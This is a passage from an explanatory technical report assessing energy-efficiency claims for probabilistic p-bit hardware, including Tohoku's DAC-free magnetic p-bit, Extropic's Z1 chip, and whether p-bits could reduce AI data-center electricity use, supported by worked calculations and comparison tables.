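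That count gives the success probability p, from which researchers calculate the time to solution, usually defined as the time needed to find the ground state at least once with 99% probability:

time to solution = tₐ × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

Here tₐ is the length of one anneal. If half the runs succeed, seven runs are enough. At a success rate of 10% it takes 44, and at 1% it takes 459. Slower cooling raises p but also makes each run longer, so *Optimized simulated annealing for Ising spin glasses* (2014) recommends searching for the run length that gives the shortest total time. If every problem gets the same long run length instead, small problems take longer than they need to, and the time can appear to grow more slowly with size than it really does.

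Neither Tohoku University nor OPUS Lab has given p or tₐ for the DAC-free p-bits, and tₐ could vary widely depending on how fast the junctions update. Ten thousand updates per p-bit would take 50 microseconds with junctions that update every 5 nanoseconds, but 10 seconds with junctions that update every millisecond.

Results also vary between spin glasses of the same size because their random couplings differ. *Classical Simulated Annealing Using Quantum Analogues* (2021) therefore compared two annealing methods on 100 random versions of each of its spin-glass problems. Five years before the DAC-free test, *Performance benefits of increased qubit connectivity in quantum annealing 3-dimensional spin glasses* (2020) tested D-Wave's machines on 8 × 8 × 8 spin glasses. The researchers ran batches of 500 anneals, from 2 to 256 microseconds long, until the presumed ground state had appeared at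 least 50 times, and then calculated the time to solution at the best run length.

The Santa Barbara group applies similar standards to its digital machines. For the million-p-bit project, Aadit and colleagues tested ten spin glasses at each size, running each one ten times. They reported how far the final energy stayed above the best known value and how long the machine took to come within a given distance of that value. They also measured the power of a smaller six-FPGA version at 150 to 180 watts. Multiplying power by time to solution gives the energy to solution, the most direct way to compare efficiency on the same problem. The 512-spin result includes neither power nor time to solution.

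## How much power does the design save?

Tohoku University gave no figures to support its claim that the DAC-free p-bit needs "far less area and power than alternatives", and Live Science reported that the team had published no benchmarks. The later study by Onizawa and Hanyu, which cites the DAC-free paper, has no power figures either.

It is also unclear which "alternatives" Tohoku University meant. Compared with a magnetic p-bit that has a DAC, the new design saves the converter's energy minus what its own delay circuits use. An all-digital p-bit has no DAC, so any saving over it has to come from replacing its pseudo-random number generator and lookup table.

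### Where the energy of one update goes

A p-bit update uses energy for four things: producing a random bit, setting the odds, calculating the weighted sum, and moving data, which includes fetching couplings from memory and sending the new value to the neighbors. The DAC-free design mainly changes how the circuit sets the odds. Its annealing method could also reduce memory traffic, and running without a schedule saves the energy needed to distribute precisely timed clock signals.

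A random bit takes little energy if the junction is fast. Kurebayashi and colleagues put the power of a p-bit with a fast junction at about 20 microwatts. At one random bit per nanosecond, that comes to 20 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Current flows through the junction whether or not it flips, so at the same power, a junction that needs a millisecond for each new bit would use 20 nanojoules per bit, a million times as much.

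Singh and colleagues simulated an all-digital p-bit with a high-quality random number generator, using a model of a 7-nanometer chip process. It needed 293 femtojoules per bit. A magnetic p-bit running at 20 microwatts uses less energy per bit only if its junction produces a new bit at least once every 15 nanoseconds or so. With a slower junction, it would have to run at lower power to match the digital design.

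Setting the odds takes energy with or without a converter. Many DACs draw a steady current, while a delay line uses energy mainly when a signal passes through it. In the simplified OR-gate example, a junction with a relaxation time of 1 nanosecond needed a chain of about 300 gates. If each gate used 0.1 femtojoules to pass on a change, an assumed but plausible figure, the chain would use 30 femtojoules each time the junction flipped, more than the 20 femtojoules for the random bit itself.

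The weighted sum probably uses a large part of the total power. Singh and colleagues cite earlier estimates that it takes at least half of a p-computer's power, but they left it out of their own energy figures. The power it needs varies a lot with the circuit, since an analog grid of resistors and a digital adder compute the sum very differently.

The overall saving depends on how much of the machine's energy the improved part originally used. If that share was f and the part's energy use falls to a fraction r of its original level, the whole machine saves a fraction f(1 − r) of its energy. The shares in this table are hypothetical.

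| Share of energy before the change | Saving if the part falls to a tenth | Saving if the part disappears | Overall reduction if the part falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 1.1-fold |
| 30% | 27% | 30% | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 5.3-fold |

Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. Onizawa and Hanyu write that converters or similar analog circuits can account for most of a large machine's area and power. Kurebayashi and colleagues warn that peripheral circuits could become the main use of energy. For p-bit systems, they give the example of the multiplying and adding needed to compute the weighted sum.

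The saving depends on how much power the digital-to-analog converters (DACs) draw compared with the rest of the circuit. Kurebayashi and colleagues estimate that specialized analog circuits for the weighted sums would need about as much power as the p-bits. As a rough calculation, if a p-bit, its weighted-sum circuits and its DAC each draw 20 microwatts, removing the DAC saves a third of the total, minus whatever power the delay circuits use. To save 90%, the DAC would have to draw 360 microwatts, nine times as much as the p-bit and its weighted-sum circuits combined.

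A fair comparison would also use an efficient converter, one that has 3 or 4 bits and serves several variables. Measuring the saving against a separate 12-bit DAC for every p-bit would exaggerate the benefit.

### The 2024 estimate for a single p-bit

The Santa Barbara and Tohoku groups have published energy estimates for earlier magnetic p-bits. A 2024 study by Singh and colleagues in *Nature Communications* compared a magnetic p-bit with digital ones. Tohoku University's Japanese press release about the study, *製造容易性に優れた確率論的コンピュータを開発* (2024), reports that the magnetic p-bit needs about four orders of magnitude less area and about three orders of magnitude less energy.

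That headline overstates the energy saving by a factor of about seven. According to the same release, the magnetic p-bit needs 0.0003 times the transistors and 0.007 times the energy of the best digital one. That is an energy reduction of about 140-fold, or two orders of magnitude, as the paper also reports.

Even the 140-fold figure depends on the digital circuit chosen for comparison and the energy assumed for the magnetic p-bit. A linear-feedback shift register uses fewer transistors than a generator called Xoshiro but produces lower-quality random numbers. A complete digital p-bit needs a lookup table as well as a generator. For the magnetic p-bit, the release's ratio implies about 2 femtojoules per bit, a figure Singh and colleagues took from a 2019 estimate. The 20 microwatts given in the later review by Kurebayashi and colleagues imply 20 femtojoules per bit at one bit per nanosecond.

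| Digital circuit (simulated) | Transistors | Energy per random bit | Advantage of a 2-femtojoule magnetic p-bit | Advantage of a 20-femtojoule magnetic p-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register alone | 1,122 | 23 femtojoules | 11-fold | 1.2-fold |
| p-bit with shift register | 5,150 | 145 femtojoules | 71-fold | 7-fold |
| p-bit with Xoshiro | about 11,000 | 293 femtojoules | 143-fold | 15-fold |

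The fairest digital baseline depends on the task. Singh and colleagues trained a network of 5,640 digital p-bits on 100 images of handwritten digits. After 1,000 rounds of training, the network reached about 40% accuracy when shift registers generated its random numbers and 100% when Xoshiro did. The more resource-intensive Xoshiro is therefore the right comparison for machine learning. Optimization can work with poorer randomness, so the p-bit with a shift register is a fairer baseline there.

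These figures don't measure the benefit of removing a DAC. The magnetic p-bit in the comparison is the conventional kind with a voltage input, and the count includes its three transistors and junction but not its DAC. The DAC-free design might bring real chips closer to the 2024 estimate, but only if its delay circuits use little energy.

### The 2022 estimate for a whole machine

In its Japanese release of December 2022, Tohoku University claimed a larger improvement of about five orders of magnitude more computing performance than conventional computers running the same kind of algorithm, with about one order of magnitude less power. The large numbers come from a projection in the release, which also reports a measurement.

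For the measurement, the team emulated up to 7,085 p-bits on an FPGA, using magnetic junctions for physical randomness, and factored numbers as large as 52,193,789. UC Santa Barbara's *Researchers Develop a Scaled-up Spintronic Probabilistic Computer* describes combining junctions with an FPGA as a way to build much larger networks than those in earlier demonstrations. The machine made about 106 flips per nanosecond at 33 watts. For the projection, the team assumed a dedicated chip that makes a million flips per nanosecond at 20 watts.

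Dividing power by flips per second gives the energy per flip. The table also includes Singh and colleagues' prototype and the typical figures they use as a baseline for GPUs and TPUs, two types of processor widely used for AI.

| Machine | Flips per nanosecond | Power | Energy per flip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or TPU | about 10 | about 100 watts | 10 nanojoules | Existing hardware |
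| FPGA with 7,085 emulated p-bits, 2022 | 106 | 33 watts | 0.31 nanojoules | Existing hardware |
| FPGA timed by five slow junctions, 2024 | 0.000032 | about 30 watts | 940,000 nanojoules | Existing hardware |
| Chip with a million magnetic p-bits | 1,000,000 | 20 watts | 0.00002 nanojoules | Projection |

The 2022 machine was about 32 times as efficient per flip as the GPU baseline. Its 7,085 p-bits, all built in the FPGA's ordinary digital logic, averaged 15 million updates per second each. The result is therefore mainly evidence for specialized digital circuits and doesn't show that magnetic devices save power.

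The 2024 prototype used about 94,000 times as much energy per flip as a GPU, because its junctions took about a millisecond to switch while the FPGA kept drawing about 30 watts. An all-digital machine on an FPGA draws about the same power. The prototype was a test of whether random junctions could drive a correct computation, so its poor efficiency is weak evidence of how efficient an integrated chip would be. But it does show that the 2024 headline was not based on a measured energy saving.

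The projected chip has a million p-bits, each with a 1-nanosecond junction. Singh and colleagues divide its 20 watts equally between the p-bits and the weighted sums, allotting none to DACs. They also assume that each new value reaches neighboring p-bits before the next flip, which is difficult with such fast junctions. Kurebayashi and colleagues later raised the estimate for the p-bits alone from 10 to 20 watts and expected the complete system to use less than 100 watts. At 100 watts, it would still use 100,000 times less energy per flip than the GPU baseline, if all the flips were useful.

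That baseline includes papers from 2009 and 2019, and newer processors would probably narrow the gap. Energy per flip is a fair measure only for networks with similar connections, because updating a p-bit with six neighbors takes far less work than updating one connected to hundreds.

### The Singapore machines

The best recent measurements come from a group at the National University of Singapore. In July 2026, the university's engineering college announced two papers in *Nature Communications*, both with Yang Shuhan as first author (NUS CDE, 2026). The first describes a processor with 144 magnetic random number generators that solves quadratic assignment problems, such as placing factories at different sites to minimize the distance goods travel between them.

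The processor was 3.2 times as fast as a CPU and used 58.3% less energy. Spintronics-Info's *Researchers demonstrate spintronic probabilistic processors that outpace CPUs on optimization problems* (2026) adds that the same system was 123 times as fast as "conventional Gibbs sampling" and used 98.3% less energy.

The 58.3% saving over the CPU means the processor used 2.4 times less energy, and the 98.3% saving over the Gibbs sampling baseline means it used 59 times less. If both comparisons cover the same problems, the Gibbs sampling baseline took 38 times as long as the CPU and used about 25 times as much energy. The comparison with the CPU is therefore the better guide to whether the processor would save energy in practice.

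The processor saved energy by finishing sooner. It used 41.7% of the CPU's energy in 31.3% of the time, so its average power was about a third higher than the CPU's. It relied on both parallel hardware and parallel trial annealing, an algorithm designed for that hardware, so the result doesn't separate the magnetic devices' contribution from the algorithm's.

The second paper concerns a machine with 250 junctions, first described in *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine*. Updating clusters of p-bits in parallel made it ten times as fast on sparsely connected problems, with no change to the hardware. If its power stayed the same, each solution took a tenth of the energy. The machine has a DAC channel for every junction, and removing these converters would have saved less energy than the new algorithm did, unless they used more than 90% of the machine's power.

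Another magnetic design has the same baseline problem. *An Ultra-Low Power and Fast Ising Machine* describes a chip that uses a voltage instead of a current to make its magnetic junctions switch at random. The chip needs less than 40 femtojoules per update. The paper presents this as a 1,000-fold improvement over earlier magnetic machines driven by currents, which doesn't show how the chip would compare with a GPU.

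### Energy to solution

The energy to solution matters more to a user of an optimization machine than the energy per flip. Kurebayashi and colleagues also list the inverse of the energy to solution, which is the number of solutions per second per watt. Many tasks don't need the perfect answer, so the success probability p can also be the chance that a run comes within, say, 1% of the best known result.

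Energy per solution takes into account that updates using less energy can also be less useful. Suppose that removing the DACs cuts a machine's power by 30%, but coarser probabilities and delayed information lower the success rate of each run from 50% to 30%. Reaching a 99% chance of success then takes the time of 12.9 runs instead of 6.6. The machine without DACs therefore uses 36% more energy per solution, despite its lower power.

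Onizawa and Hanyu found that longer annealing partly compensates for coarse inputs, so longer runs may use up some of the power saved by a simpler circuit. This trade-off is especially important for this design because they place DAC-free p-bits at the lowest end of input precision.

Energy to solution can be compared only between machines solving the same problem. The benchmark table in the review by Kurebayashi and colleagues, which has no entry for p-bits, lists less than 10 millijoules for a GPU method with 100 spins and 4.15 joules for an optical machine with 100,000 spins. It also lists about 75 nanojoules for an array of magnetic oscillators, but that figure uses a simulated solution time, and the largest array in an experiment had four spins.

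The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of chip. *Pushing the Boundary of Quantum Advantage in Hard Combinatorial Optimization* (Chowdhury, Aadit and colleagues, 2025) compared an enhanced form of parallel tempering with a method that imitates a quantum annealer by linking many copies of the problem. On three-dimensional spin glasses with 2,687 spins, parallel tempering reached much lower energies, meaning better solutions, with the same computing resources. A comparison of two machines' power use would therefore be biased if one ran a better algorithm than the other.

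The same research also points to a strong rival to the DAC-free design, the all-digital chip. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their tests on CPUs and FPGAs, and projected that specialized digital chips would be orders of magnitude faster and much more energy-efficient. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Probabilistic Computers Keep Winning* (2025), the group simulated a chip with 3 million p-bits that it believes TSMC could build with existing technology. Two years earlier, Singh and colleagues had argued that all-digital machines would remain prohibitively expensive beyond 10,000 to 50,000 p-bits. If the newer assessment is right, the most demanding baseline for a magnetic p-bit is a large digital chip, which also needs no converters.

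### A measurement that would settle the question

The simplest useful test would compare the power used by two p-bits, one with a DAC and one without, made in the same chip process with the same kind of junction. The researchers would need to run both at the same update rate and over the same range of odds, and count the power used by the delay circuits and any calibration. This would show how much power removing the DAC saves within a p-bit, but not in a complete machine.

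A test of complete machines would need at least three versions: one with DAC-free p-bits, one with shared converters of about 4 bits, and one with all-digital p-bits. Each should solve the same set of problems, using the annealing schedule and update method that suit it best. The researchers would measure the power of the entire system, including memory, weighted sums, communication and any host processor, and report the energy each version needs to reach a solution of a fixed quality. Separate power figures for each part would show how much of any difference came from removing the converters. Running a well-optimized GPU program on the same problems would show whether any of the three is better than hardware already on sale.

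Inference needs a different test because its goal is to estimate probabilities, not to find a single best answer. A suitable measure is the energy needed to estimate a set of probabilities to within a given error. A machine would score poorly if its bits flipped quickly but its results were biased, or if its successive samples were nearly identical.

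## Could p-bits run the AI models that use most of the electricity?

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

Data centers' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by data centers built mainly for AI grew 50%, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. A more efficient AI chip would reduce only part of these totals, because they also include ordinary online services and other equipment. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists storage, networking, cooling and backup power.

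### Where a language model spends its energy

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, a transformer multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of stored weights, an operation called matrix multiplication. Hoefler (2025), a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, said in a lecture that this operation makes up more than 95% of the computation. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token.

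The chip also has to fetch the weights and the key-value cache, a record of the earlier text, from memory. *TeLLMe v2* (2025), a paper on running language models on FPGAs, reports that extra computing circuits help little in this phase because memory is often the bottleneck. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (Lee, Delacour and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, works on six texts of 30,000 tokens each, every step moves about 15 gigabytes of weights and 24 gigabytes of cache.

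That step produces six tokens, one for each text. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the program needs one random number to choose among them. Six 32-bit random numbers take up 24 bytes, compared with 39 gigabytes of other data. Making those numbers with p-bits would save practically nothing.

As with removing the converters, the share of the work that changes limits the saving. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) express this as Amdahl's law in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*. If a new chip takes over a share x of the work, the whole task can become at most 1/(1 − x) times as efficient. P-bits can therefore make a large difference only if someone changes the model or algorithm so that random sampling replaces much of the multiplication or data movement.

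### Models that are random by nature

Boltzmann machines need the least change, because a p-bit network is already one. Training adjusts the couplings until the network, running freely, produces the same patterns as the data. For each connected pair of p-bits, the training program raises the coupling if the two agree more often in the data than in the network.

Suppose that two features agree in 90% of the training examples, so the average product of their values (+1 or −1) is 0.8. Two p-bits with a coupling of 1 agree 88.1% of the time at β = 1, which gives an average product of 0.762. To match the training data, the coupling should rise to about 1.10. But the program can only estimate the network's average from samples, and it takes about 285 independent samples to reduce the statistical error to 0.038, the size of the gap. The program needs new samples after every adjustment. This sampling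 is slow on ordinary computers, which is one reason other neural networks overtook Boltzmann machines, but p-bits could speed it up.

Existing demonstrations are small. The network of 5,640 digital p-bits that learned handwritten digits was trained on only 100 images. For larger models, Aifer and colleagues describe a proposal in which p-bits would simulate the random neurons while GPUs handle the large matrix operations and calculate how to adjust the weights.

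Bayesian networks, such as the one relating rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, are also well suited to p-bits. In *Probabilistic computing with p-bits*, Kaiser and Datta (2021) emulated systems with thousands of p-bits and argued that dedicated hardware could greatly speed up randomized algorithms, including those for Bayesian networks.

A feedforward network, in which signals pass through layers from input to output, is closer to the neural networks in common use. At the 2023 IEDM conference, researchers from Santa Barbara and Tohoku showed such networks with p-bits based on magnetic junctions (sMTJs). Each layer depends on the values of the layer before it, so the layers must be updated in order, as in a Bayesian network. Running the same input repeatedly gives a range of answers, which can indicate the uncertainty in the network's output.

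Speeding up these models would have little direct effect on data centers, because data centers mostly run other things. Even Extropic, which sells p-bit hardware, says that transformers are the dominant type of model and account for an enormous share of the work on today's AI chips.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, video and molecular structures, use more randomness than language models do. During training, a program gradually adds noise to real examples, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate an output, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually adding a little new randomness at each one.

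The values in an image can take more values than 0 and 1, and the noise usually follows a bell curve. The Santa Barbara group therefore developed Gaussian p-bits, or g-bits, which it presented at IEDM in 2024. A g-bit outputs a random number from a bell curve with an adjustable center and width. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (Singh, Mohseni-Rajaee and colleagues, 2026) describes building one from several connected p-bits. Eight p-bits give 256 possible values, and the group implemented three such g-bits on an FPGA. G-bits provide suitable noise, but they don't change the neural network, where most of the computation in today's diffusion models takes place.

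The 2026 study changes the algorithm so that sampling makes up more of the computation. In the standard version for two-valued data, each value flips with probability η at every noising step, independently of the others. A p-bit does the same if its input is its own previous value and β = arctanh(1 − 2η). A flip probability of 10% corresponds to β = 1.10, and 50% corresponds to β = 0, an infinite temperature. After ten steps at 10%, a p-bit has a 55.4% chance of holding its original value, so little of the original pattern remains.

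Singh and colleagues replaced this independent noise with the dynamics of a connected network, a method they call correlated diffusion. At each noising step, every p-bit updates once in a fixed order, based on its neighbors, while the temperature rises. The noise therefore follows the structure of the system being modeled. Setting all the couplings to zero and keeping each p-bit's previous value as its input restores the standard version.

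To reverse a step, a neural network uses the noisy configuration to estimate the probability that each p-bit was originally +1. The program draws a complete guess at the original configuration from these probabilities. It then runs the p-bit network ten times from that guess, adding noise up to the level just below the current one. Each run produces a candidate for the previous configuration. The program picks one candidate at random, weighting each by how likely it is to have led to the current configuration.

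The group tested the method on two physics models, a magnet with 2,500 spins and a spin glass with 1,000. In both cases, the generated samples matched reference simulations better than samples from independent diffusion did. In the spin glass, though, pairs of generated configurations tended to be too similar, and the typical energy was slightly off.

Generating one sample took 100 reverse steps and 49,500 rounds of updates, or 49.5 million updates for the 1,000 spins. Singh and colleagues compared how efficiently different hardware makes 32-bit random numbers. The last column below gives the energy needed to make the random numbers for one sample, at one per update.

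| Hardware | Random numbers per second | Power | Random numbers per joule | Energy for one spin-glass sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (measured) | 1 trillion | 280 watts | 3.5 billion | 14 millijoules |
| FPGA (measured) | 15 trillion | 25 watts | 600 billion | 0.08 millijoules |
| sMTJ chip (projected) | 31 trillion | 2 watts | 15.6 trillion | 0.003 millijoules |

The projected advantage over the GPU is about 4,500-fold, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. This comparison covers only the generation of raw random numbers, not the weighted sums, the memory or the neural network. The FPGA also uses shift registers, the same simple random number generators that limited the handwritten-digit network to about 40% accuracy.

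Correlated diffusion creates most of the sampling work that p-bits would do efficiently. Independent diffusion needs only about 100,000 random updates for the same 100 steps, around 500 times fewer than correlated diffusion. Both versions run the neural network at every step, so correlated diffusion saves energy only if better sampling allows a smaller network or fewer steps, which the group did not test.

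The method also requires known couplings, which are available for a spin glass but not for photographs. Singh and colleagues suggest first learning approximate couplings from the images, perhaps with a Boltzmann machine, but say this is untested. For now, correlated diffusion is useful for physics and perhaps optimization, but not for making image generation more efficient.

### Sampling inside attention

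Attention is the part of a transformer that uses earlier text. For each new token, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a stored list, called a key, for every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average a second stored list for each token, called a value. The keys and values make up the cache, so this step moves a lot of data when the text is long.

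Lee, Delacour and colleagues treat the attention weights as probabilities. Their method, called SANTA, draws a limited number of tokens at random according to the weights and averages only the values of those tokens. Suppose three tokens have weights of 70%, 20% and 10% and values of 10, 20 and 40. The exact average is 15. A single draw gives 10, 20 or 40, with a standard deviation of 9.2. Averaging 100 independent draws still gives 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.92. Tokens with tiny weights rarely come up, so the chip seldom has to fetch their values.

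In tests with Llama-3.1-8B and texts of 32,768 tokens, 128 draws per query were enough to match the accuracy of full attention. On a task of finding specific facts in a long text, the model scored 98.25% with sampling and 98.35% without. Four queries share each set of stored values in this model, so it read at most 1.6% of them.

The attention step ran up to 1.5 times as fast on an ordinary GPU, and text generation as a whole ran up to 1.25 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the model still has to read 15 gigabytes of weights per step. SANTA also has to read every key to calculate the attention weights. If values make up half of the 24-gigabyte cache, not reading them at all would make generation at most 1.44 times as fast. Lee and colleagues argue that moving less data and doing fewer multiplications should also save energy, but they did not measure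 energy use.

SANTA needs few random numbers. The draws can be independent, or the program can pick one random starting point and space the draws evenly through the probability distribution. Even spacing is more accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, 64 independent draws gave 63.6% accuracy, while 64 evenly spaced draws gave 76.4%, close to the 78.1% of full attention. Evenly spaced draws need only one random number per query, so using a p-bit to make random numbers with little energy would bring almost no benefit.

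A second technique in the same paper is closer to what p-bits do. It turns each number in the query into −1, 0 or +1 at random, with the chance of a nonzero result proportional to the number's size. Wherever the result is 0, the chip can skip the corresponding part of every key. With four random versions of each query, a small model called BitNet 2B scored 64.5% on the mathematics problems, compared with 65.7% normally, and each query needed 67.5% of the key data. But queries in this model share keys in groups of four, and together the four queries needed 97.9% of the data. Making one random choice for the whole group reduced this to 84.7% and the score to 63.8%.

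In September 2026 the Santa Barbara researchers extended their method in *SANTA++* (Lee, Pratt and colleagues, 2026), which also avoids reading every key. The program divides the earlier tokens into small groups with similar keys and chooses one key to represent each group. It scores the groups by comparing the query only with these representative keys. It then draws groups at random, favoring those with high scores, and reads all the keys and values in the groups it draws. To correct for the unequal chances, it divides each group's contribution by the probability of drawing that group.

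With Qwen2.5-7B, another model of similar size, SANTA++ kept 95% to 98% of the full score on three sets of long-text tests while reading 28% to 31% of the cache. Generation ran 1.23 times as fast on a laptop GPU. The method did worse on tasks that depend on a single detail among many similar ones, and accuracy on one of these fell from 89.6% to 60.2%. Drawing more teams improves accuracy but reduces the savings.

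SANTA++ uses more randomness than SANTA because it adds a random number to every team's score, and a text of 32,000 tokens can have around 8,000 teams. That could eventually give p-bits a role. But both methods already run on GPUs, using random numbers the GPUs generate, and save time by reading less memory. These methods make today's hardware a stronger competitor to a p-bit chip.

### Extropic's probabilistic transformer

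Extropic has the most direct plan for running language models on p-bits. In *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (October 2025), Extropic claimed that its hardware could run generative AI with "radically less energy" than GPUs. Extropic (2026) announced on July 30 that it had signed a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand its technology and bring production to the United States. The letter is a step toward funding and provides little evidence of how well the company's chips perform.

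The company's Z1 chip has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. They are made from ordinary transistors, without magnetic junctions, and run at voltages low enough for electrical noise to matter. A 50-megahertz clock updates the p-bits in color groups. Z1 therefore uses neither of the DAC-free design's main ideas, magnetic randomness and self-coloring. However, it keeps its couplings next to the p-bits, which avoids fetching weights from a separate memory for every calculation.

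In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* introduced a family of transformer-like models for this chip. A neural network works with ordinary numbers, but a p-bit produces only −1 or +1, so the chip represents numbers as averages of p-bit outputs. A p-bit with input I has an average output of tanh I, so an input of 0.5 gives an average of 0.46. Many neural networks apply the same function to a weighted sum, so averaging the output of one p-bit gives the output of one artificial neuron.

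The inputs need a similar encoding. Z1T represents each number with four p-bits, worth 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Each p-bit adds or subtracts its amount, which gives 16 possible totals between −15/32 and +15/32. The group represents values between these totals by switching between two of them. For example, it can represent 0.3 by giving 9/32 in 70% of samples and 11/32 in the other 30%.

Each additional binary digit of precision in an average takes four times as many samples. The next table applies this to one p-bit with an average near zero, using Extropic's estimate of 13 femtojoules per sample.

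| Samples | Typical error, on a scale from −1 to +1 | Time at 50 megahertz | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.64 microseconds | 0.4 picojoules |
| 128 | 0.09 | 2.6 microseconds | 1.7 picojoules |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 20 microseconds | 13 picojoules |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 200 microseconds | 130 picojoules |

Extropic's speed estimate uses 32 samples, which leaves an error of 0.18 in each neuron. Neural networks can tolerate a lot of noise, so this error may be acceptable. The company's published results do not establish whether it is, because Extropic trained and tested the models in software without rounding the values that pass between layers to the chip's encoding.

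Neurons are also limited to four inputs, because each p-bit has only 16 connections and each input number takes four p-bits. The featured model's layers are 512 numbers wide, and a neuron in an ordinary transformer of that width would have at least 512 inputs. Extropic also replaced standard attention with a simpler version and moved the operations that Z1 cannot perform to an FPGA beside it.

The company claims this combination is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as an H100, a widely used data center GPU made by Nvidia. The figure comes from a model of both systems' energy use, not a measurement, and it depends heavily on how close the H100 comes to its peak speed.

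| Share of H100 peak speed | H100 energy per token | Advantage of Z1 with FPGA | Advantage of Z1's part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 microjoules | 139-fold | 4,680-fold |
| 50% | 8.17 microjoules | 28-fold | 935-fold |
| 100% | 4.09 microjoules | 14-fold | 468-fold |

The headline claim is based on the first row. Extropic notes that large language models reach about 40%, which would make the advantage about 35-fold. But it argues that very sparse models use GPUs much less efficiently.

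The comparison also assumes that the H100 runs a dense version of the model, with 11.55 million weights. In Z1T, each neuron uses at most 4 of every 512 weights, and the rest are zero. The H100 therefore does at least 128 times as many multiplications as the sparse model needs. A GPU cannot skip scattered zeros efficiently, as Extropic points out, but nobody would choose to run this model on one. A fairer comparison would have the H100 run the smallest dense model that predicts text equally well.

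The Z1 system would use an estimated 0.29 microjoules per token, 97% of it in the FPGA. This estimate leaves out the data traffic between the two chips and the model's last step, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Running that step on the FPGA would raise the total to about 136 microjoules, more than 460 times the original estimate. The H100 figures also leave out this step, so they cannot be compared directly with the higher total. Still, nearly all the energy of the complete Z1 system would go to work that its p-bits do not do. Extropic suggests that a GPU or another accelerator could handle the last step instead.

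Extropic assumes that the FPGA draws a constant 1.5 watts and estimates that one token takes 58.8 microseconds. If the FPGA stays on for all of that time and works on a single token, it uses 88 microjoules, about 300 times the estimate for the whole system. That estimate is therefore plausible only if many tokens share the FPGA or if it uses almost no power when idle.

In its speed comparison, Extropic did measure the GPU. The H100 took 102 microseconds per token with optimized software, compared with an estimated 58.8 for Z1. But the GPU was processing one text at a time and using only a tiny fraction of its capacity. Extropic acknowledges that processing many texts together would make the GPU substantially more efficient.

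Llama-3.1-8B has about 700 times as many weights as the dense version of Z1T. Z1 has about 2.1 million couplings, and each weight uses four of them, so one chip can hold at most about 534,000 weights. Storing Llama's 8 billion weights would take about 15,000 chips, even if the model could work with only four inputs per neuron. Using fewer chips would mean repeatedly loading new couplings, which would bring back the data movement the design is meant to avoid. Extropic did not model how many chips its system would need.

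The DAC-free p-bit could use the same averaging method, but it would have additional problems with speed and accuracy. Z1T runs 25 layers of sampling in sequence, with 32 samples per layer, so each token requires 800 updates. These would take 4 microseconds with junctions that produce a new value every 5 nanoseconds, but 0.8 seconds with junctions that take a millisecond. More samples reduce random error, but if coarse delay settings give a p-bit the wrong odds, its average stays wrong however long it runs. This supports Onizawa and Hanyu's view that the DAC-free design is unsuitable for work that needs fine numerical control.

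### The case for changing the hardware and the models together

Aifer and colleagues argue more broadly for chips that compute with physical effects. They say that conventional chips use energy to suppress noise, keep signals synchronized and make information flow in only one direction. A chip that tolerates noise and uneven timing can avoid some of this energy use. It may also need far fewer parts, since multiplying two numbers can take tens to hundreds of transistors in a conventional circuit but only a few components in one that computes with physical effects. Camsari, who leads the Santa Barbara group, is a co-author, as are several employees of Normal Computing, a company that develops such chips.

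They also argue that transformers owe part of their success to GPUs. GPUs are very good at matrix multiplication, so algorithms that relied on it could grow and improve fastest. If so, it is unfair to judge a new chip only by how well it runs models designed for GPUs. Researchers could instead design models that do more of their computation through sampling, as correlated diffusion does, which would raise the share x in Amdahl's law.

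This is a good reason to do the research, but it is not evidence that the new models will be as capable. The performance results Aifer and colleagues cite come mostly from optimization. One machine solved problems with 1,440 spins more than 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor, but they note that such prototypes often lose their advantage on larger problems because loading and reading data takes time. Many also perform poorly on dense problems, in which most variables interact.

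Density is a serious obstacle for language models too. Extropic trained standard transformers with between 4 and 128 inputs per neuron and compared them with fully dense ones. The dense models performed better for the same number of training operations, and the sparse ones had to be deeper and wider to have as many weights. Extropic argues that a sparse operation on Z1 takes much less energy than one on a GPU. That may be true, but its largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what commercial models use, and trends at that scale may not continue.

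The need for precise arithmetic is a weaker objection. Aifer and colleagues point out that neural networks can often work with very low precision, sometimes with two-valued weights, and Z1T uses 4-bit weights. But GPUs also benefit from low precision, so this advantage is not unique to p-bits.

Any new chip also has to compete with conventional systems that are improving quickly. According to the IEA, better hardware and software have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage over today's systems would disappear within two years, unless the new chip benefited from the same improvements. Some software advances, such as better training data, would carry over, but others, such as faster programs for dense matrix multiplication, would not.

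These rapid gains have not reduced total consumption, because people use AI more and give it harder tasks. The agency reports that generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as giving a simple text answer. Even if a p-bit chip cut the energy needed for each task, data centers could still use more electricity than before.

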